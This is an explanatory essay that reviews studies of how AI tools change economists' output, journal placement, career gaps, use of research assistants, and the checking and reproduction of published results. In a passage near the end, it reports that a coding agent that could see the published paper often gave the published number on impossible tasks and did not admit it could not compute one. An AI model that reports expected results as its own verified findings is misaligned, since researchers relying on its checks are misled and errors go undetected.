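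The adjusted figures don't replace the original ones, because AI may itself have raised the number of papers. Suppose ChatGPT helps a researcher finish a weak paper they would otherwise have abandoned, and a minor journal accepts it. AI has then lowered the researcher's worst placement. Holding the number of papers fixed removes both this effect and the greater chance of an extreme placement that comes with publishing more papers, and the study provides no way to separate the two.

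Some of the 2.8% may also be luck that the adjustment misses. In the dice example, a second paper raises the best result by 28%, a third by a further 11% and a fourth by a further 6%. An adjustment that adds the same percentage for every extra paper would understate the effect of the second, which matters most for people who publish about once a year.

A stronger best paper helps a researcher's career even if it is due to luck. Filimonovic and colleagues point out that hiring, promotion and funding decisions often give most weight to a researcher's strongest work.

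### Why saved time may go into more papers

AI-assisted writers' output rose 72% and their placement rose 1%, so they seem to have used most of any time they saved to publish more papers instead of better ones. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why a researcher might rationally do this even if AI were free and never made mistakes.

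In their mathematical model, a researcher first spends a fixed time s on discovery, which means finding an idea and running the first tests. This reveals the project's value, v. The researcher can then drop the project and start another, or develop it. Development begins with required work, such as making figures, formatting and submitting, which takes time a. Optional work, such as further analysis and better prose, then takes time b. The researcher's reward is v × u(t), where t is the total development time, a + b, and u(t) is the share of the project's potential that the researcher has realised. This share is zero until the required work is done, then rises towards 1 with diminishing returns.

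The researcher wants the highest possible reward per month over a long run of projects. Call that rate λ. It is also what a month would earn if the researcher moved on, so the best rule is to keep improving a paper until another month would add less than λ. At that point

v × u′(t) = λ

where u′(t) is the extra share of the potential gained per extra month. Anything that speeds up research raises λ. An extra month on the current paper then costs more in forgone projects, which is a reason to stop sooner.

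Duede and colleagues work through three cases:

- If AI shortens discovery, researchers become choosier about which projects to develop, and develop each one less thoroughly.
- If AI cuts the required work, weaker projects become worth publishing, and researchers again develop each one less thoroughly.
- If AI speeds up the optional work, researchers develop each project more thoroughly, because the extra improvement per month outweighs the higher value of their time.

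Thoroughness therefore falls in two of the three mathematical cases, but this count does not indicate how likely each case is.

To illustrate the size of the effect, this invented example assumes that all projects are equally valuable and that each takes six months of discovery and required work. Optional work realises 63% of a project's potential after three months and 86% after six. The table gives the researcher's best choice in each situation.

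| What AI does | Optional work per paper | Share of potential realised | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 months | 78% | 1.1 |
| Halves discovery and required work | 3.4 months | 68% | 1.9 |
| Doubles the speed of optional work | 2.9 months | 86% | 1.3 |
| Both | 2.3 months | 78% | 2.3 |

When AI speeds up everything equally, the number of papers doubles and their thoroughness does not change. The effect on papers therefore depends on which part of the work AI speeds up most. The chatbots of 2023, which mainly drafted and tidied text, probably fit the second row best. An agent that runs a dozen robustness checks in an afternoon is closer to the third row.

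A fall in thoroughness does not always make the average published paper worse. If AI mainly speeds up discovery, researchers publish only their better ideas, which may make up for the less careful development. If it mainly cuts required work, the ideas are weaker and the development is thinner, so the average paper gets worse. Even then the researcher's total reward rises, by 43% in the second row of the table. But the model leaves out the time referees and readers spend on the additional papers.

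Duede and colleagues also assume that journals and employers do not change their behaviour. This is a strong assumption in economics, because referees decide on much of the work that is optional in the model. An author whose referees want three more robustness checks can't stop early. If referees ask for more checks because they know that AI makes them easy, papers could become more thorough even when AI mainly saves time on formatting.

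In economics, the direct evidence on effort suggests that papers written with AI are not thinner. Fourie found that working papers disclosing AI use were longer and credited more research assistants than the same economists' other papers. However, the economists may have used AI mostly on their largest projects, and a long appendix may not have been prepared carefully.

### What a journal's standing can't show

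Journal placement ranks papers against one another. If every economist's work became twice as good, the *American Economic Review* would still publish a little over 100 papers a year, and average placement across the profession would hardly change. Placement can therefore show whether AI-assisted writers moved ahead of other researchers, but not whether economics papers improved.

Fixing every journal's score at its 2019 value can also hide declines in journal quality. A journal that has since tripled in size by accepting weaker papers keeps its old score, so an author who moves there from a stricter journal with the same 2019 score shows no change in placement. Authors can also raise their placement scores by moving to a topic whose journals score higher. Filimonovic and colleagues say they cannot fully separate such moves from better placement of comparable work.

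Published papers are also only those that survived review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that, across all submissions to computer science conferences including ICLR, referees rated papers written with AI help lower than the rest. The gap came largely from rejected papers and disappeared among accepted ones. The sample of AI-aided papers was small, accounting for only 349 of the 14,884 paper-review pairs for accepted papers at ICLR 2025.

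The same selection occurs in the social sciences. *More Versus Better*, written by editors at Organization Science, notes that studies of published articles mix what authors did with what editors selected and changed. According to *More Versus Better, Part III*, the journal's editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to referees. A study of only its published articles would miss nearly all of these papers. The Basel figures have the same limitation, because placement could stay stable even if researchers wrote many more weak manuscripts that no journal accepted.

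Expert ratings of individual papers would be a more direct measure of quality. Filimonovic and colleagues defend journal placement as a measure by citing Thelwall and colleagues (2023), who found that journals with higher average impact tend to publish articles that experts rate more highly. That supports comparisons between large groups of papers, but, as McKenzie points out, citations differ more within journals than between them. A language model could rate every paper at little cost, but *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that an AI referee could judge whether a finance paper was correct and clear, but not whether it was important. Writing style can't replace expert ratings either, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication among AI-assisted preprints.

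### Readers, citations and topics

AI-assisted papers are newer on average than the papers they are compared with, so they have had less time to collect citations and look worse in a simple count. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 69,209 articles on health informatics, the use of data and computing in medicine. AI-assisted articles had fewer citations in total, but the team found no consistent difference when it counted citations over the same length of time after publication for every article. The AI-assisted articles appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor. Feng and colleagues did not follow individual authors, so the difference in journals may reflect who uses AI as much as AI's effect on the papers.

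*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured outcomes by comparing preprints by the same last author, usually the senior researcher, before and after ChatGPT's release. Its main subject was whether national restrictions on ChatGPT work. In August 2023 the team's AI detector flagged about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, and 11% of those from countries with access. Countries without access therefore could not serve as a comparison group for measuring AI's effect on quality.

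On bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint archives for biology and medicine, AI-assisted preprints gained about two percentiles in views and downloads, enough to move a preprint from the 50th percentile in its field to about the 52nd. Neither citations nor the impact factor of the journal that later published the paper changed significantly, on these archives or on arXiv. Bao and colleagues suggest that AI may help scientists produce more work but not better work. Another possible explanation, they say, is that attention can grow for many papers at once, while places in top journals are limited.

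The result for journals is too imprecise to contradict the Basel study. On bioRxiv and medRxiv, the estimate is zero, but the data are compatible with a gain or loss of about three percentiles. On arXiv, the range is more than twice as wide, since only 1,803 observations had a journal to compare. The data end in March 2024, when researchers mostly used AI to polish text with early chatbots. They also include hardly any social science, and economics was a small field among the eight in the arXiv sample.

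Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report much larger effects in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to find the 310,957 that used AI as a research method. These papers received about twice as many citations a year as others. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. An earlier version put the gain in papers published at 67%.

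AI use seemed to narrow the range of subjects that science as a whole studies. Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and the pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The team suggests that scientists who use AI gather around questions with plenty of data, which can bring each of them more citations while the field as a whole explores less.

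Little of this carries over to economics. The sample covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and deliberately excludes economics, business, political science, psychology and sociology. Most of the AI in it is older machine learning, such as image classifiers. Hao and colleagues describe their results for generative AI as preliminary and say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. A similar narrowing in economics might mean more papers on data anyone can download and fewer on records that take a year to obtain, such as the pupils' files in the school-breakfast example. Feng and colleagues found a possible early sign of narrowing in health informatics, where AI-assisted abstracts were closer to the centre of their topics than others. They caution that this could as easily reflect clearer writing as less variety, since a paper can use its field's standard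 language and still contain a new result.

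## Which researchers gain the most?

Among researchers who write with AI, those in countries whose languages are far from English and those early in their careers have raised their output most. In the Basel study, output in 2025 was up 97% in the linguistically distant countries, compared with 57% in English-speaking ones, and up 82% for early-career researchers, compared with 64% for the rest. Men and women gained equally. The language result is the firmest, because a study of preprints found the same pattern. The career result is in doubt, because two economists found that AI widened the gap between senior and junior economists. They also found that economists without research assistants gained ground on those who had them.

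### Use and benefit

One group can gain more from AI than another because more of its members use it or because each user gains more. If 60% of young researchers use AI and each user publishes 20% more papers, young researchers as a group publish 12% more. If 30% of older researchers use AI and each user publishes 40% more, the older group also publishes 12% more, even though each older user gains twice as much.

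Filimonovic and colleagues estimate the gain per user by comparing the AI-assisted writers in each group with members of the same group whose vocabulary had not shifted. The 97% estimate therefore does not depend on how many researchers in those countries use AI.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the growth of AI use across science as a whole. It compares scientists by language, publication record, seniority and the prestige of their institutions. If the social sciences are similar, AI has probably raised these groups' total output both because they gain more from using it and because their use has grown faster.

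### Distance from English

Filimonovic and colleagues grouped researchers by the country where they work. The English-speaking group covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand. The distant group covers 42 countries in the bottom third of an index of linguistic closeness to English, including China, Japan, Egypt, Finland and Hungary. Countries in between, such as Germany and Spain, belong to neither group.

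| Group | Output in 2025 | Average journal placement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries far from English | +97% | +2.3% |
| English-speaking countries | +57% | No clear change |
| Early-career researchers | +82% | No clear change |
| More senior researchers | +64% | +1.5% |

AI users in linguistically distant countries also began publishing in slightly better journals, while AI users in English-speaking countries did not. This is consistent with the idea that awkward English used to make it harder to get into good journals, and Filimonovic and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a disadvantage.

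The grouping by country is rough. A Korean economist at an American university counts as working in an English-speaking country. An economist in Pakistan or Malawi counts as far from English, although English is an official language in both countries. These errors probably make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is. The matching could make the gap look larger, because the team matched researchers on their country's closeness to English but not on the country itself. If the AI-assisted writers in the distant group were more often in China and the comparison authors more often in Japan, any faster growth in Chinese research would look like an effect of AI.

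In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar gap in preprints, using authors' names as a clue to their first language. AI adopters with Asian names posted 88.9% more papers on SSRN than they would have without AI, against 46.2% for adopters with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On arXiv the figures were 43.0% and 23.7%. Names are also an imperfect guide, since many people with Asian names grew up speaking English, but their errors differ from those of a country index, so the same measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap in both studies. However, both studies identify AI users from the text of their papers, and a method that wrongly flags more papers from one group will inflate that group's measured gain.

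The preprint data end in June 2024, when chatbots mostly helped with wording, which matters most to people who write in a second language. In the Basel data, the language gap was still 40 percentage points wide in 2025. Agents that clean data and write code might narrow it because they help native speakers as much as anyone, but papers published in 2025 may reflect work done with older tools.

### Career stage

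Filimonovic and colleagues expected early-career researchers to gain more from help with writing because they have had less time to learn the conventions of their field. They count researchers as early-career for seven years after their first paper, the limit the European Research Council uses for its Starting Grants. The sample includes only people who had published before ChatGPT's release, so it leaves out the newest researchers.

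Younger researchers' larger gain might come from taking to new tools more readily, as Filimonovic and colleagues point out, rather than from a greater need for help. Classification errors could also produce a difference as small as 18 points, for example if output varies more among younger researchers. But established researchers usually have more unfinished projects that AI could help them complete, which should raise their gain.

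A group with a larger percentage gain also does not necessarily add more papers. Suppose senior researchers publish 0.8 papers a year and younger ones 0.5. A 64% gain brings the seniors to 1.31 papers, and an 82% gain brings the younger researchers to 0.91. The gap between the groups widens from 0.30 papers a year to 0.40, even though the younger group's output grew faster.

In experiments in other occupations, inexperienced workers usually gain more from AI than experienced ones. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, describes this as the typical result when researchers direct everyone to use AI and train them to use it. Because everyone uses the tool, those experiments measure only how much it helps, not who would choose to use it.

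Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang found a different pattern among economists in *Equalizing or Polarizing?* (2026), Jiang's job-market paper at the University of Michigan. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), they combined NBER records of economists' working papers and journal publications, measures of AI-assisted writing taken from the text of papers, and a survey of 227 academic economists.

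Jiang and Wang found that greater exposure to AI was associated with a larger gap in output between senior and junior economists. Because juniors used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, Jiang and Wang conclude that seniors get more out of AI when they use it. They found only weak evidence that AI raised the average economist's output of working papers, so AI may have affected the distribution of output among economists more than the total.

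The survey is small for this kind of comparison. If about 100 of the 227 respondents were junior, an estimate like "half of junior economists use agents" would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Why AI could widen one gap and narrow another

In Jiang and Wang's model, AI takes over execution, the routine work of carrying out a study. This helps researchers with little support and also makes accumulated expertise more valuable. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once.

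Every economist in the example works 2,000 hours a year. Each paper needs 600 hours of execution, such as cleaning data and writing code, plus 200 hours of thinking from a senior economist or 400 from a junior one. A research assistant, if there is one, does 400 of the execution hours. AI then halves the execution hours left to the economist.

| Economist | Papers a year without AI | Papers a year with AI |
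|---|---|---|
| Senior, no assistant | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Junior, no assistant | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Junior, with an assistant | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The senior economist's lead over the junior without an assistant grows from 25% to 40%. The senior thinks faster, so execution takes up a larger share of the senior's time per paper, and cutting execution time helps the senior more. The junior with an assistant was 67% ahead of the junior without one, but this lead shrinks to 40% because the assistant was already doing most of the work that AI speeds up.

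Heavier AI use by juniors would counteract this widening. If AI made the unassisted junior's execution three times faster and the senior's twice as fast, the junior would publish 3.3 papers and the senior's lead would fall to 20%. For the gap to widen even though juniors use AI more, seniors must gain considerably more from each use than in this example, or gain in some other way.

In the model, gaps can also narrow at first and widen later if AI becomes better at conceptual work. The example cannot produce that result, because if AI halved everyone's thinking time as well, the senior's lead would only return to 25%. A later widening would require experts to get more conceptual help than others from the same tool, perhaps because they can tell which of its ideas are worth pursuing.

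### Can both results on seniority be right?

The Basel and Michigan results can both be right because they describe different people. Only NBER affiliates can post in its series, so even its junior authors have mostly had excellent training, and many work at universities where colleagues read their drafts. They probably need less help with writing than the average young social scientist in the Basel sample, who may work in any of dozens of countries and publish in any Scopus journal.

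The studies also measure different outcomes. Filimonovic and colleagues count peer-reviewed articles, giving an article in a minor journal the same weight as one in the *American Economic Review*. Jiang and Wang look at NBER working papers and publication in leading journals. Writing assistance could easily help a young researcher publish one more article in a specialist journal without bringing them closer to publishing in a leading one, where the question and the research design matter more.

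The studies also measure AI use differently. The Basel study covers only AI-assisted writing, while Jiang and Wang's survey can also capture the use of agents. Finally, the gap in the number of papers can widen even when the junior group's output grows faster in percentage terms, as in the example of 0.8 and 0.5 papers.

The Basel result is the better guide for social scientists in general, because it covers far more people and a far wider range of journals. Jiang and Wang's result is more relevant to young economists competing for posts at leading departments, though it rests on a small survey and a barely detectable average effect. A randomised trial would help, and Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered one for more than 400 economics students, whom they divide by test scores to see whether stronger or weaker researchers gain more.

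### Gender

In the Basel study, output in 2025 was up by about 72% for both women and men, and the effect on journal placement did not differ significantly by gender either. The team inferred gender from researchers' names.

Tang and colleagues (2025) compared how men's and women's output of preprints on SSRN changed after ChatGPT appeared. Men's productivity rose 6.4% more than women's, according to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Gender disparities in the impact of generative artificial intelligence*, and this widened an existing gap. In a follow-up survey, men said that they used generative AI more often than women did and that it made them more efficient.

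Both findings can hold if a larger share of men than women use AI. Suppose men and women initially publish equally, half of the men and a third of the women use AI, and every user publishes 40% more. Men's output then rises 20% and women's 13%, so men's output rises about 6% relative to women's, close to Tang and colleagues' figure. The gain per user, which the Basel study estimates, is 40% for both sexes.

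Tang and colleagues' survey suggests that men also benefit more from each use, but the Basel figures do not support this. The survey's respondents judged their own efficiency, and people who use a tool often may rate it more highly. Comparing all men with all women assumes that the gap in their output would have stayed the same without ChatGPT. If women's output was recovering more slowly from the pandemic for other reasons, this comparison would wrongly attribute the slower recovery to AI. The Basel comparison within each sex avoids this problem, but it still has the other problems of identifying AI users from their papers. If the difference in gains comes mainly from how much men and women use AI, training and access could close much of it.

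### Economists without research assistants

Research assistants clean data, write code and search the literature, mostly for economists who have grants or work at rich universities. Economists without assistants must do this work themselves or leave it undone. They have the most to gain from AI agents, which do many of the same tasks for the price of a subscription.

Jiang and Wang's results fit this expectation. After ChatGPT's release, according to EconoTimes, economists without assistants published a higher proportion of their papers in leading journals. Researchers on smaller teams appeared to post more working papers and publish faster. In separate estimates, greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with and without assistants.

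Comparisons like this can mislead if people move between the groups. If some well-funded economists stopped hiring assistants because AI could do the work, they would join the group without assistants and raise its average, even if economists who never had assistants published no better than before. Grouping economists by whether they had an assistant before ChatGPT would avoid this.

### Are economists giving up their assistants?

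Wallsten found that the share of NBER papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% to 37% after ChatGPT's release. Authors who published in the series in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after the release, so a change in who publishes there cannot fully explain the fall. The fall comes entirely from papers that credit nobody. The assistants whom authors still thank do not each appear on more papers, although one might expect them to if AI let each assistant cover more projects.

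Wallsten is cautious about the result, partly because acknowledgments reflect customs about whom to thank as well as whom the authors hired. Those customs may have changed now that departments call many of their assistants predoctoral fellows, but when Wallsten also counted predoctoral and research fellows, the share still fell by about two points compared with 2018 and 2019. A bigger problem is that economists have to learn how to specify and check an agent's work before they can do without an assistant. Wallsten expects changes in hiring to appear before changes in papers.

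The fall also doesn't match disclosed AI use. The table shows the four large NBER research programmes in which the fall was statistically significant.

| Programme | Change in share thanking an assistant, 2025–26 against 2018–24 | Papers disclosing AI use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset Pricing | −10.0 points | None |
| Monetary Economics | −7.9 points | 4% |
| Economic Fluctuations and Growth | −5.1 points | 3% |
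| Public Economics | −4.8 points | 3% |

Only the Asset Pricing result stays significant after correction for the 20 programmes tested. Asset Pricing researchers may use AI without disclosing it, but the table gives no reason to think they use it more than researchers in other programmes.

In the small series on statistical methods, where only 2 of 28 papers thanked an assistant in 2026, the fall in thanks to assistants does go with disclosure. The same researchers had not given up assistants in general. They had thanked one in 48% of their earlier NBER papers, and did so in 39% of the 18 NBER papers they published outside the small series in 2026. They seem to have done without help on methods papers in particular, perhaps because such papers need self-contained code and little data collection. Among econometric methods papers outside the small series, the share thanking an assistant fell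 less, from 38% to 32%.

The drop is probably real, but it could still be due to chance. If the true share in the series were still 29%, its lowest in any earlier year, two or fewer credits would occur about once in 200 tries. But Wallsten looked through 20 groups of papers, which gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one result that rare by chance. Another year of papers could settle the question.

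### More AI and more assistants

Fourie found little sign that research assistants are disappearing. Across 23 institutional working-paper series, the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026. At NBER alone, the half-yearly share varied between 32% and 41%, so a fall of three points is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more research assistants than other papers by the same economist, on top of an average of 0.83. Fourie found that the whole difference came from papers that disclosed using AI for work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. Papers that disclosed using it only for writing credited no more assistants than usual.

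Fourie's explanation is that economists attempt larger studies when each analysis takes less work. Whether research assistants gain or lose work then depends on how many more analyses a team runs. A team that runs three analyses at 100 hours each needs 300 assistant hours. If AI cuts the time to 50 hours per analysis, the team needs fewer assistant hours than before if it runs five analyses (250) and more if it runs seven (350).

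Economists may instead use AI mostly on their largest projects. Leaving out the few papers that credit more than eight assistants cuts the difference by about two-fifths, and the estimate also depends largely on a few series. More names on papers would not necessarily mean more jobs, since an assistant who worked on one paper last year and three this year adds two credits without working an extra hour.

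These findings are compatible with Jiang and Wang's. Economists who never had an assistant can use AI in place of one, and those who already have assistants can use it to give their assistants bigger projects. Wallsten's data are also consistent with a third response, in which some economists with assistants stop using them on certain papers.

### What this could mean for training

Many economists learn the trade by working as research assistants. Assistants receive supervision, modest pay and a letter of recommendation that counts in doctoral admissions. Fourie cites a model by Garicano and Rayo (2025) in which this arrangement survives only while the junior's work is worth at least what it costs a senior to teach and supervise them.

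Suppose a professor spends 100 hours a year supervising an assistant whose work would take the professor 300 hours. The professor saves 200 hours, and the assistant gets trained. If AI lets the professor do the same work alone in 60 hours, supervising the assistant takes 40 hours more than using AI. The professor then has no practical reason to hire an assistant, although the next generation of economists still needs the training.

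Studies of how much people gain from AI cannot measure its effect on who gets hired. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, argues that experiments which give workers an AI tool miss the firms that decide not to fill a post. The Basel estimates have the same limit, because everyone in the sample had published before ChatGPT's release. AI could help young researchers who are already working in the field and still make it harder for others to enter it.

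Evidence on jobs outside academia is mixed. Fourie cites two studies that found less entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and a third that found only small average effects on the labour market. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people using AI could do much of the council's analytical work.

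Even if the number of assistants holds steady, their work may teach them less. An assistant who builds a dataset from raw files learns to notice odd values and to see what might bias a result. Fourie suggests that one who mainly reviews AI-written code may learn to check work without learning these basic skills. Papers would thank both assistants in the same way, so acknowledgments do not show which kind of training economists now provide.

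## Which research tasks does AI speed up or improve?

AI agents have improved most clearly at working with existing code and data. They can rerun a published analysis, find errors in it and speed up its calculations. ChatGPT sped up writing in one experiment, but the participants were not researchers. Agents also analyse new data quickly, but two agents given the same data and question can reach opposite results. In tests on economic theory from May 2026, AI made suspected errors easier to check but did not reliably find errors unaided. Hardly anyone has measured whether AI helps economists choose better questions.

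### Writing

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and managers. The participants did short writing tasks typical of their jobs, and a random half could use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and their texts scored 18% higher for quality. Filimonovic and colleagues cite this experiment to support their assumption that AI makes text easier to produce.

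A press release is easier to write than the introduction to a paper, and writing is only part of research. If writing takes a quarter of the time spent on a paper and AI cuts writing time by 40%, the whole paper takes 10% less time and output rises by 11%. That is far below the 72% gain in the Basel study.

Huang and colleagues registered a trial that comes closer to research. In the first round, every economics student has up to two hours to write a research proposal in English on an assigned topic, without AI. The proposal must review the literature, explain what is new, and name a suitable model and data that the student could obtain. Assistants record the students' screens to enforce the ban on AI. In the second round, the treatment group may use AI. In the third, the students are split into four groups of 100. One group gets AI training and permission to use AI, one gets only the training,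 one gets only the permission, and one gets neither. This design separates the effect of the tool from the effect of learning to use it. Graders score the anonymised proposals, and the team also compares grammar, coherence and time taken.

The team planned to finish in December 2025, but the trial's registry entry still listed no results in February 2026. With 100 students in each group, a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could miss a modest effect of training.

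### Coding and computation

Filimonovic and colleagues compared coding-intensive subfields with writing-intensive ones. In 2025, AI-assisted writers' output was up 97% in the coding-intensive subfields and 62% in the writing-intensive ones. The coding-intensive sample is small, and the team calls the comparison exploratory. The evidence is also indirect, because marker words do not show whether a researcher used AI to code.

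In *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026), Wallsten describes a report on broadband subsidies that took about two weeks and that he estimates would once have taken him a year with a research assistant. He chose the questions, research designs and comparison groups, while Anthropic's Claude assembled the data, wrote the code and ran the regressions. OpenAI's agent Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate the results, and 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables matched; the other two were rounding errors. But Codex started from the data Claude had assembled and checked only parts of how Claude had built them, so both agents could have missed some errors in the data. The time saving is also one researcher's estimate, since nobody did the same project without AI.

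A much larger test applied AI to papers that economists had already published. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that authors publish so that others can reproduce their results. The packages belong to articles that the top five journals have published since 2000. A language model worked through each package in three steps:

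1. It reran the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones and tested how sensitive they were to small changes in the data.
2. It looked for a faster or more accurate way to do each calculation.
3. It looked for a useful extension that kept the article's goals and assumptions.

The second step covers two kinds of improvement. A reimplementation does the same calculation with better programming, for example replacing a slow loop with a single operation on the whole table. A reformulation changes the mathematics, for example using an exact formula instead of approximating the answer with thousands of simulations. In 496 articles, one or both kinds made a calculation more than ten times faster at similar or greater accuracy. In 923 articles, about a fifth of the total, the model built an extension.

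Cutting a regression from twenty seconds to two saves researchers little time, but cutting a simulation from two weeks to a day lets an economist try versions of a model that previously took too long to run. It is unclear how many of the 923 extensions the original authors would have wanted to include. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results, and the team describes the work as ongoing.

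### What a flagged discrepancy means

In the first step, the workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total. A flag means that at least one result from the rerun differed from the published one, which does not necessarily make the article's conclusion wrong. The cause could be a serious coding error, a typing mistake in a table, a newer software version, random numbers in a simulation or a mistake by the language model.

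Articles also contain so many numbers that a high share of articles will have at least one discrepancy even if almost every number is right. The 48 social science papers in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) have an average of 296 filled table cells each. If each cell had an independent 0.5% chance of not matching, a paper with 296 cells would have a 77% chance of at least one mismatch (1 − 0.995²⁹⁶). If the chance per cell were 0.1%, the paper's chance would be 26%.

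Studies by human checkers give a better idea of how many discrepancies matter. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on rechecks of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but the checkers found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. The figures are compatible because a coding error does not always affect a main result.

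A more recent check also found many more flagged issues than serious errors. *The Economist* worked with the company Refine to check 100 papers accepted by the top five journals in 2026 (quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the sensitivity of results in 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This finding needs careful interpretation because an article may report a hundred estimates, and some will be close to zero. An estimate that falls from 0.01 to −0.01 has changed by 200%, although both values may mean "no effect". The change matters much more when it affects an article's main estimate.

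### Checking other researchers' results

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on checking published research. It randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, with 288 researchers in 103 teams across seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published article from the original data and code, find coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds under other reasonable choices.

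Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams could not read the article, the code or the data, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its instructions.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
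| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results no better and no faster than the human-only teams. They found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In focus groups, their members said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times do not support this. The teams may have searched the code less carefully because they expected ChatGPT to catch mistakes, but the experiment did not test this. The organisers offered no reward for good performance, so some teams may have made less effort than an editor or a rival would.

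The result for AI-led teams is out of date. ChatGPT's 2024 models often lost track of long files and invented file paths, and the organisers call the 37% a lower bound. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were about things older models could not do.

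Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The team could reproduce nearly all the results by hand, so failures were usually due to the agent. Claude Code, working alone, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or because the code contained a file path from the original author's computer. Claude Code repaired such problems every time.

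That ranking does not hold across tests. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code, and the best performer used an OpenAI model. The three best agents got the same sign as the published coefficient 85% to 91% of the time. The team traced most failures to papers that did not fully describe their methods, and fewer to the agents' mistakes.

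Agents are less reliable as independent checkers when they can see the published results. Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the published paper, both agents recognised this every time. With the paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to report the published number instead of saying it could not calculate one. An agent that copies published numbers would miss discrepancies.

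AI has also become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured recall, the share of known errors that a model finds, in policy evaluation papers. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one reached 99% on papers with a single known error. Recall does not count false alarms, which a referee or author would have to investigate. Newer models would probably have helped the AI-assisted teams find more errors, but would not necessarily have stopped people from relying on them too much.

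### Analysing data

When the answer is not known in advance, speed is easy to measure but accuracy is not. Human teams often reach different results from the same data because they make different but reasonable choices. Economists call this spread in results nonstandard error, as distinct from standard error, which measures uncertainty due to the sample.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents, like human research teams, reach different results from the same data. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and six questions about how the market had changed. The agents worked separately and used two models, Sonnet and Opus. The experiment cost $1,558, while a study that put six similar questions to 164 human teams took about 27 years of work.

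| What the agents estimated | Middle half of the estimates, change per year |
|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.6% to −6.2% |
| Volatility within the day | +3.0% to +3.5% |
| Market efficiency | −0.7% to +1.7% |
| Trading volume | −4.6% to +6.1% |
| Effect of trades on the price | −13.2% to −2.9% |

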